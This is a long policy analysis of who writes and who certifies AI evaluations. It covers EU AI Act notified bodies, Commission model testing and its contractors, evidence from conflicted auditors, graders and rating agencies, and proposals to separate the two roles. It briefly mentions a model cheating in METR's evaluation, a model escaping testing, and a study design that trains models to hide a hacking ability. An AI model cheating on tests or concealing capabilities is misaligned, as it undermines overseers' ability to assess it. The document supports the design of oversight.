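Article 43 specifies which systems need a notified body. The provider of Tally, a hypothetical system that ranks job applicants, assesses it itself. Article 9 requires the provider to choose suitable metrics and thresholds before testing, so the provider writes the test, sets the pass mark, runs the test and signs a declaration that Tally complies. Turnstile, also hypothetical, recognises the faces of banned fans at a football stadium. Its provider must hire a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards, in which case it may assess Turnstile itself. Finishing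 the standards will therefore tend to reduce outside assessment of biometric systems.

AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules follows a third route. If a medical device needs a notified body under those rules, the same body would also check its AI. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of medical device notified bodies, supports this route as efficient and calls for member states to coordinate the designation of these bodies because time is short. Team-NB's members would get the work, but device makers would also benefit from having one assessor instead of two.

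A notified body reads the provider's technical documents and can ask for more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. A certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

### May a notified body write the standard?

Under the European Commission's *Article 31*, notified bodies, their top managers and their assessors may not be "directly involved in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems", or do consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The rule is broader than California's because it covers work on any high-risk system, not only work for the company under assessment. The preceding paragraph, reproduced in *Article 31 requirements relating to notified bodies*, requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its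 competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system.

None of this stops a notified body from writing standards or tests. Article 31(12) even calls for notified bodies to take part in European standards organisations, be represented there, or at least keep up with the standards. An employee could help draft a standard and later assess products against it.

The danger is greater with tests than with standards. A committee has to agree on a standard, so one notified body can't easily skew it. A notified body's own test needs no such agreement, and the provider may be the only outsider who sees the results. Providers also choose and pay their notified body, so the scheme has the same issuer-pays problem as American product testing.

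### Late standards and few assessors

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and no draft reached public enquiry until the one on quality management in October 2025. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the EU then postponed the high-risk rules for providers through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to allow time to put the standards and other support in place.

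The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, most high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The requirements have not changed.

Countries have also been slow to designate notified bodies. Standard Intelligence's *Notified bodies*, a vendor's guide, reports that they had designated only a small number by early 2026. This hardly matters for products like Tally, which never need one. But providers of biometric systems will have to use notified bodies if the standards are late again, and there may be too few to meet demand.

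Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing, and following these has the same legal effect as following the standards. The Commission would then write the detailed requirements for high-risk systems too, but it would not certify the systems.

### Companies on the standards committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies and that far fewer came from civil society. The group objected that the EU had handed political questions, such as how much bias a hiring tool may show, to a private committee that industry dominates. Self-assessment strengthens this objection, because Tally's provider could help write the standard and then declare that its own product meets it.

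Defenders of the system reply that companies have much of the technical knowledge, and that a standard offers no protection if nobody can apply it. They also point out that national standards bodies cast the votes, not individual companies, and that groups representing consumers, workers and small firms may take part. Article 40 requires participants to ensure a balanced representation of interests. The Commission also reviews each standard before listing it and can refuse to list it.

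National voting limits what one company can do, but a multinational can send staff to several national committees, while a consumer group may struggle to send anyone to one. The Commission's review is a better protection, but it comes late, when providers are waiting for the text and a refusal would mean another delay. The membership count shows who had the chance to weaken the standards, but critics would need to compare the drafts and find safeguards that were removed to show that those members did so.

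### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act does not require providers to obtain a certificate before releasing a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission, providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice also asks these providers to use outside evaluators in most cases, but they choose the evaluators themselves.

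The Commission's AI Office can test a model independently when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 92*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

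*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, gives the European Commission better access than most outside evaluators have had. The Commission can demand access to everything the provider's own employees can reach, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and source code. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the test. This addresses the problem Epoch AI faced with FrontierMath, where testing a model through its developer's servers could reveal the questions.

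In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. This gives the Commission some control over release, but only once it suspects a problem.

The Commission would be judging a model partly by its own test, so the provider's right to challenge that test matters. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a fine. The provider can see redacted versions of the documents that the findings mention, and a few outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted versions. Those experts could look for faulty questions without showing the questions to the provider's staff. But the Commission may withhold its internal documents, and the July rules do not specify whether a secret test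 counts as an internal document.

### Who writes the Commission's tests

Some test writers work for the AI Office. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises a post whose tasks may include developing benchmarks, running evaluations and investigating infringements. One person could therefore write a test, give it to a model and help investigate the model's provider. The advertisement mentions conflict-of-interest rules, but if they resemble most such rules, they cover ties to companies and not the pride people take in tests they wrote themselves.

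Contractors will write many of the other tests. A tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth is for software for testing agents. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9.08 million.

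For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could occur and at what thresholds. They then write evaluations that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and draw up a procedure and reporting template for risk assessments. They also brief the office on new models and incidents and carry out complex evaluations on request.

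FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, leads the CBRN lot for three years. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. It is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. One of its CBRN partners, SecureBio (2026), will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests to fill gaps, and carry out quality assurance. CAISI had already awarded SecureBio a contract for biological tests. Using tests from the same organization could make European and American results easier to compare, but both governments might also miss the same danger.

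The consultancy Technopolis Group holds the sociotechnical contract until the end of 2028. It will write evaluations and a "technical compliance toolkit", and run further evaluations as needed. It earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice, so it has a role in both the rules for providers and the tests that may show whether providers follow them.

The Commission decides whether a provider has broken the law. The contractors will advise on the evidence by proposing thresholds, assessing models and reporting what they find. The thresholds are not legal pass marks, though an official with no better figure might treat them as such. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a *Science* paper in which AI Office staff studied how demanding tests should be.

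### Could a contractor judge a model with its own test?

Suppose a model crosses the consortium's threshold for biological risk, and the Commission asks the same consortium to confirm the result with a more complex evaluation. The consortium would be reluctant to find fault with its own work, as test authors usually are.

The July rules on appointed experts do not require the evaluator to be someone other than the test's author. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. It does not have to consider who wrote the test. None of the listed factors automatically disqualifies an expert. A provider may object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

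SecureBio reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, which may create a more familiar kind of conflict of interest. The Commission would probably have to consider that relationship before asking SecureBio to evaluate an Anthropic model. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few experts in biological risk to choose from.

The Commission could deal with the authorship problem more cheaply by having a contractor from one lot check another lot's tests, although FAR.AI could not check the manipulation tests it had worked on. It could also ask the scientific panel to check tests. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Panel members who validate a test should not also run it. At present, the Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, even after the panel has raised an alert about the model.

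### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations, and that the office can test the models itself if the answers are inadequate. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

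The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The whole office had about 125 in October, and the Commission hopes to hire about 40 more people for enforcement in 2027 if the budget allows. Understaffing would lead the Commission to examine fewer models or examine them later, but it would not create a queue like NIST's.

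More staff would not solve every access problem. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. Threatening a provider with a fine does little if another government forbids it from granting access.

Whether the Act covers models still in testing is also disputed. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that it does not. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing but do if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could have investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack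 but could not have insisted on testing them beforehand.

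## Field evidence on examiners with a stake in the result

When the European Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider the expert's business ties but need not consider whether the expert wrote the test. How much each matters is partly a question of fact. Researchers have measured how examiners with a stake in the result behave in pollution control, schools and finance, but not in AI.

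### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules require auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years, bar firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allow the regulator to strike off an auditor who files false reports.

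Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the pollution audit reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Their report to one of the study's funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing work because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

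The researchers and the regulator then ran a randomised trial at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 joined a new one, which differed in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced repeat measurements, or "back-checks", of a random fifth of the readings;
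- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges back-check some of the plants that had stayed in it. For particulates (dust and soot), the auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, with 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Factories that clean up only as much as the law requires could also produce a cluster just below the limit, but the back-checks would then have shown the same cluster.

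Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some bias remained under the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of particulate readings in the band below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

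Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

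This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had ignored the reports, as it mostly had before, honest auditing might have made them more accurate without changing anything else.

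The conflict of interest in Gujarat came from how the auditors were chosen and paid. They ran the tests but did not set the legal limits or devise the standard procedures for measuring pollution. The back-checkers used the same procedures, so they could catch an auditor who invented a reading but not a flaw in the method. A similar back-check on an AI evaluator would show whether it had reported a model's score honestly, but not whether the test measured anything useful.

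The trial can't separate the effects of its four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because an unsupervised auditor could keep the extra money without doing better work. More government inspection was not an obvious substitute either. In a parallel experiment, Duflo and colleagues raised the number of inspections at some plants from roughly two to four a year, and their preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

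J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, says it is reasonable to expect similar results if these reforms are adapted to other audit markets, but the published paper warns that its findings may not apply to other sectors. The incentive to please a paying client probably carries over to AI evaluation better than the reforms do. Gujarat had agreed pollution limits and 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, whereas AI has few qualified evaluators and often no pass mark.

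### Teachers who graded their own schools' exams

New York's Regents exams help decide who graduates from high school. Pupils take them in five core subjects, with scores from 0 to 100. During the 2000s, a pupil needed 65 in each subject for a Regents diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a lesser diploma. The state supplied the scoring instructions, but teachers at the pupil's own school graded the answers.

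In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed about 1.6 million of these exams, taken by some 515,000 New York City pupils between 2004 and 2010. They had no second set of grades to compare with the teachers', so they looked for manipulation in the distribution of scores. When many pupils take an exam, the number who deserve each score should change gradually from one score to the next, with no large jump from 64 to 65.

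Suppose the pass mark is 65 and, based on the scores well above and below it, we would expect 500 pupils to score between 60 and 64 and 100 to score exactly 65. The school instead reports 300 in each group. That is 200 fewer than expected just below the pass mark and 200 more than expected at it, so teachers probably raised the scores of about 200 of the 500 pupils who would have narrowly failed, or 40 per cent.

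Dee and colleagues did the same with real scores. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution, leaving out the scores near each pass mark, and compared the curve with the actual numbers. They estimate that teachers inflated more than 40 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6 per cent of all exams. The method can't identify which pupils benefited. It would also miss a teacher who was equally generous at every score, because that would leave no jump at the pass mark.

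The researchers considered innocent explanations for the jump at 65. Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly that score, because only graders had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores. State tests for younger pupils also had important pass marks, but the state graded them centrally, and their scores showed no such jump.

A more plausible explanation is a rule that required teachers to regrade maths and science exams that first scored between 60 and 64. Honest regrading would have lowered some scores and raised others well past 65, but almost all the extra exams in these subjects landed exactly on a pass mark. The rule was also badly designed, because teachers had to check for mistakes only in exams that had narrowly failed. An AI evaluator that checked only failed runs for technical errors would likewise pass too many models, even if it did each check honestly.

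New York changed the system in two steps after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on an earlier analysis by the same researchers, according to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016). In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading exams that had just missed the pass mark, and manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools grade the exams at central sites, and manipulation disappeared. Most of the improvement therefore came while teachers were still grading their own schools' pupils. Because the reforms came in this order, it is impossible to tell whether central grading alone would have eliminated manipulation.

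A rule against financial ties would not have stopped the teachers from inflating scores, because money does not seem to have been their motive. They inflated scores at least as often before New York began judging schools by their exam results. In an experiment that paid schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets, including Regents pass rates, teachers inflated 41 per cent of the scores near a pass mark, compared with 44 per cent in schools outside the scheme. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing.

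The share of scores close to a pass mark that teachers inflated also varied between schools, from about 24 per cent near the bottom of the range to about 56 per cent near the top. A subject department's habits tended to persist if its teachers stayed and to fade if they left. An average for a whole profession can therefore hide large differences between examiners who work under the same rules.

Inflating a score helped some pupils and harmed others. It raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. Dee and colleagues think some pupils moved on without learning the basics they would have had to study again if they had failed.

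In New York, the conflict of interest was in scoring. The state wrote the exams and set the pass marks, but this did not prevent manipulation, because teachers with a stake in the results still graded the answers.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Rating agencies write their own methods, apply them and publish the results. The issuer, the company selling the bond, usually chooses and pays the agency, hence the term "issuer pays". Charging investors instead would reduce the conflict of interest, but few have reason to pay for a rating they can read for free. Regulators in many countries also rely on the ratings.

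Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle loans or bonds and sell investors shares in the payments. Many of these CDOs then collapsed. The collapses don't prove the agencies were biased, because honest analysts could also have underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices.

A study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence. It compared an agency's business-oriented team, which rated CDOs, with its internal surveillance team, which also judged them. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the agency that wrote the method, so who wrote it can't easily explain why one team did better. Closeness to the paying client is a more likely reason, although the teams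 may also have differed in skill or information.

Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Different methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the money involved.

In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with the rating agencies that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over an unwelcome rating, but the issuer could still choose a different agency for its next bond. Similarly, California's SB 813 bans fees that depend on an evaluator's findings, but a developer could still choose a different evaluator for its next model.

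Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sees a similar danger in AI auditing. She told Jefferson Public Radio that it could repeat the mistakes of bond rating, where sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Shopping can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest, because a developer that publishes only the best of several results gets the same advantage as one that retakes a test until its model passes by luck.

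AI evaluators are in a weaker position than the rating agencies were, for two reasons. A large agency had many issuers as clients and could withstand losing one, while an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients and needs their permission to see unreleased models. Bonds also default often enough for investors to learn which ratings were wrong, whereas a missed catastrophic risk can stay hidden for years. But the danger is smaller in one respect for now, because few laws make a sale or release depend on an evaluator's verdict.

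Credit rating agencies wrote their own rating methods and issued the ratings, but they were also chosen and paid by the issuers they rated. Of the three cases, theirs is the closest to an AI evaluator that certifies models against its own test. It is hard to learn from this case what combining those two roles does, because the two studies mainly concern commercial pressure.

### The missing comparison

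None of this research isolates the effect of separating authorship from certification. To do that, a study would have to compare examiners who wrote the test with others who used the same test under the same terms.

| Study | Who wrote the standard or method | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Government | How auditors were chosen, paid and checked |
| Regents exams | New York State | The regrading rule, then who graded |
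| CDO ratings | The rating agency | Which of the agency's teams made the judgement |
| Company ratings | Each rating agency | Who paid, and how much business was at stake |

In Gujarat and New York, false results were common even though the examiners had not written the standard, so separate authorship is not enough to prevent them. Neither case shows whether the results would have been worse if the examiners had written it. In the rating studies, every agency used its own method, so there is no comparison with agencies using someone else's. The California bar exam doesn't settle the question either, because it is a single case in which the author also worked in a hurry and outside its field.

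### A study that could measure the effect

In a better study, two AI evaluators would each write a test for the same dangerous hacking ability and set its pass mark, then use both tests to judge the same models. A central pool would pay them a fixed fee, and they would have no contact with the models' developers, so neither money nor access could explain differences in their judgements.

The researchers would need to know the right answers. They could take existing models and train some versions to hack well, including a few that hide the ability, while leaving others harmless. The harmless versions matter because an evaluator could otherwise get a perfect record by failing everything. The main result would be the share of dangerous versions that each evaluator wrongly passed. With invented figures, it might look like this:

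| Evaluator | Using Alder's test | Using Birch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30% | 18% |
| Birch | 20% | 24% |

On Alder's test, Alder wrongly passed 10 percentage points more of the dangerous models than Birch did. On Birch's test, Birch wrongly passed six points more than Alder did. The average of these differences, eight points, is the estimated effect of authorship. Comparing Alder's results on the two tests would not isolate this effect, because Alder's test might be worse at detecting danger. Averaging the two differences cancels out variation in the quality of the tests and in how strict the two organisations generally are.

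The evaluators would have to be free to use their judgement, as real certifiers are, because Alder and Birch would get the same result if a computer ran the test and applied the pass mark. The evaluators should be able to discard a faulty task, repeat a failed run or decide whether a model had cheated, and they should record each decision and its reason. The researchers could then see whether authors used this freedom differently.

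They should also count the faults each evaluator reports in each test. After the trial, independent specialists would review every task and list its real faults. If Alder had reported a fifth of the faults in its own test and Birch had reported half of them, that would be direct evidence that authors overlook their own mistakes. Authors might instead report more faults than outsiders, because they know their tests well and may notice problems an outsider would miss. To make the comparison fair, the outsider should get full documentation and time to practise.

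One pair of organisations would not be enough, because detecting a difference between error rates of 30 and 20 per cent would take roughly 300 judgements of dangerous models by test authors and another 300 by outsiders. Twelve organisations in six pairs could provide these if each judged 25 dangerous versions with both of its pair's tests. Somewhat more judgements would be needed in practice, because those made by the same organisation tend to resemble one another. Recruiting twelve competent evaluators might be harder than making the models.

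Evaluators who know they are in an experiment may also be unusually careful, and they have less to lose by admitting a flaw in a test when no earlier certificates depend on it. A second trial inside a real scheme would address both problems. If California began assigning auditors, as its expert advisers suggested, it could also decide at random whether each auditor used its own test or someone else's. Nobody would know the correct result for each model in advance, but a third organisation could re-examine a random fifth of the models with its own test, without telling the auditors which ones.

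## The case for dividing the roles, and the objections

Without direct evidence on authorship, the case for separating test writing from certification rests on reasoning and on experience in other fields. Kalkar and colleagues have published the fullest plan for dividing up AI evaluation, which follows four principles:

- An evaluator's findings are evidence, not a verdict.
- Those who set the rules do not apply them.
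- Those who apply the rules do not police themselves.
- Those who pay for evaluations do not control them.

Under the plan, almost every job goes to a different body:

| Job | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Decide which risks and uses need independent evaluation | Legislators |
| Write the requirements and approve test methods | Standards bodies |
| Check that the methods work | Validation institutions, such as university laboratories or NIST |
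| Evaluate a system | An IVO |
| Certify individual evaluators | Accredited certification bodies |
| Designate IVOs and review their work | A designation and oversight body |
| Assign and pay IVOs | A fund administrator |
| Settle disputes about access | An arbitration authority |
| Settle disputes about findings | A panel of other IVOs |
| Decide what the findings mean for a product | Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers |

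Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these bodies do not exist yet. Kalkar and Chowdhury, two of the paper's four authors, are affiliated with Humane Intelligence, which could win work under such a scheme.

The proposal leaves open who would write the test questions. A standards body would approve methods in general, but each IVO would propose the methods for a particular evaluation and could presumably use its own questions. The main protection is that the IVO would record a plan before testing starts, stating the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs, and would have to justify any later change. In the Heron 2 example, the test author could not have dropped the 20 cloud networks without leaving a record. A standards body could also end up checking a method it had approved, because Kalkar and colleagues would let it act as a validation institution.

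### The pooled fund

A law would make AI companies pay a fee in advance into a common fund. IVOs would bid for each evaluation with a plan, and the fund administrator would compare prices only among bids with adequate methods, staff and security. The company being evaluated could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not choose its own IVO. The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the IVO had collected its data and when it delivered its report. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto those tests.

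Compulsory funding by industry has a precedent in the fees that American drug companies have paid towards the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

The fund would remove most of an evaluator's reason to please a particular developer. But it would concentrate power, because the administrator would operate under the body that designates IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues want the administrator to have separate governance and no access to the findings. The administrator would still consider the designation body's quality reviews when assigning work, so an IVO in a dispute with that body could lose income as well as its designation.

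### A tutor for schools

Kalkar and colleagues illustrate the plan with a tutoring program that an education company has built on a frontier model. A selection committee would assign an IVO that knows about AI, education and the test methods involved, and the fund would pay it. The model's developer, the education company, schools, teachers and parents would each receive the findings in as much detail as they needed and confidentiality allowed.

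Nobody in this example certifies the tutor. Suppose the IVO reports that the tutor explains a maths problem wrongly 3 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent when the pupil writes in Spanish. Each head teacher would have to decide whether that was good enough, and two schools could reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue for independent certification to give buyers a clearer signal of which systems to trust. If buyers can't tell a trustworthy system from an imitation, they discount every company's claims, and a company that spends money on safety gets little in return. In a survey the paper cites, only 14 per cent of 56 venture capital practitioners rated their own ability to assess risk as good, and schools would probably do no better.

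A certificate is compatible with the principle that findings are evidence, as long as the evaluator does not issue it. An education authority could set the pass mark and certify the tutor based on the IVO's report. Each school would then not have to make its own judgement, and the authority would have no test of its own to defend.

### Auditors who choose their own tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the auditor's independence than on dividing roles. It argues that auditors should choose their own metrics and methods and decide what counts as success or failure. One auditor could therefore write a test, run it and judge the result. The paper's main concern is that an auditor limited to the developer's preferred tests would miss the most serious risks.

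Auditors would see confidential material such as internal risk assessments, incident reports and versions of a model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

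The proposed rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern money and jobs. Lead auditors would not be allowed to own shares directly in a company they audit. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Auditing firms would keep consulting separate and avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the warning level for a single client is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, which would be hard to stay below with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way of paying auditors. One option they favour investigating is payment by insurers, who, like UL's original backers, would lose money if an audit missed a danger.

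None of this addresses an auditor's attachment to its own test, but two of their other recommendations would help. Auditors would register their questions, metrics and criteria before seeing any results, and document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it. A second auditor could then find that the first had interpreted the results too leniently, but it might miss the same dangers if it used the same test.

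A simpler arrangement would let anyone write tests and have outside organisations run them. A common runner could give every model the same tools and number of attempts, whereas developers often use different settings for the scores they report themselves. Developers could also hand over tests they now keep private for outsiders to run on rival models. This would make scores easier to compare, but it would not improve weak tests. A developer that could choose which tests its model took would also avoid those the model was likely to fail.

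### The argument in four steps

The argument for separating test writing from certification has four premises:

1. A body that writes a test and certifies models against it has a stake in the result.
2. That stake bends its judgement.
3. Giving the jobs to different bodies removes the stake.
4. The gain is worth more than the cost.

A body that writes the test and also certifies models has a stake in defending the test, because a fault would call its earlier certificates into question. One objection is that its reputation also gives it a reason to look for faults, since a careful author would rather find one than have a rival find it. Epoch AI published the error rate in FrontierMath, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had curated. But neither had certified any models with those tests, so they had relatively little to lose by admitting the faults. The stake probably grows with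 each certificate a body issues. A new scheme could therefore let one organisation do both jobs for the first few models and separate them later, although the organisation might resist giving one up.

There is good evidence that money biases examiners' judgement, as it did among the pollution auditors in Gujarat, but little evidence on whether writing the test does too. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with forensic science, which adopted safeguards because skilled and well-meaning experts can still be biased. Someone who hopes for a particular result may notice different things, look for different evidence and present the findings differently. This makes bias among test authors plausible, but Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how such biases affect AI evaluators.

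Even if the jobs weren't divided, stricter rules would reduce an author's freedom to favour its own test, though they wouldn't remove it. An author could do little to bias the result if a scheme fixed every choice in advance and a computer scored the answers, but evaluations of frontier models still require a lot of judgement. METR, for example, had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and nobody could have listed every way in which a model might cheat.

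### What division leaves in place

Dividing the jobs removes only the conflict that comes from authorship. A certifier may still want repeat business or access to the next model.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns from a workshop with 22 experts on risk models, which estimate how likely an AI system is to cause various harms. One conclusion was that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it, a rule about business relationships rather than authorship. Some participants thought developers should write the basic risk models themselves, as long as outsiders could check, challenge or extend them. This view puts more weight on whether someone independent can reject a model than on who writes the first version.

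Dividing the roles can also leave one body too weak to do its job. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects. For each, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the resources it needed, such as computing power, funding and access to models. Teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. The two with high independence, Sunbird AI in Uganda and the SAfriSenti team in South Africa, controlled both. This finding is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion.

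Joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science divided the roles in a similar way. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published reports do not show Kenya running any models. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring.

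One body can write a test and another can run it. But an author that can't run its own test has to trust the runner's account of what happened, and a runner that had no part in the design may not notice when the test goes wrong. To check each other, both need access to models and enough computing power, which makes dividing the roles more expensive.

### What division costs

Authors usually understand their tests best. They know why they included each task and which unusual answers are correct, so a separate certifier might misread a result. Good documentation would reduce this problem, and the author could answer the certifier's questions in writing without deciding the outcome. A test that only its author can interpret is a poor basis for a certificate, because if a developer disputed the result, nobody else could review it.

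Experts are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on outside safety evaluations of frontier models. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. A field such as biological weapons may have enough specialists for only one good team.

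Two organisations could get round the shortage by exchanging tests. One would write a hacking test and the other a biology test, and each would certify models with the other's test. This would need few extra staff, but each would have a reason not to criticise the other's test too harshly. If a third organisation joined, they could arrange the exchange so that no two judged each other's work.

Sharing secret questions also raises the risk of a leak. A certifier could avoid holding the questions by running the test inside a secure system that the author controls, but the certifier would still need to see enough to judge the results. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used protected computer chips to run an evaluation without exposing either side's secrets. So far this has worked only on small systems that are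 not in commercial use. Authors can also add distinctive phrases to their questions and later check whether a model has learnt them. This may reveal that a developer trained on the questions, but it can't make them secret again.

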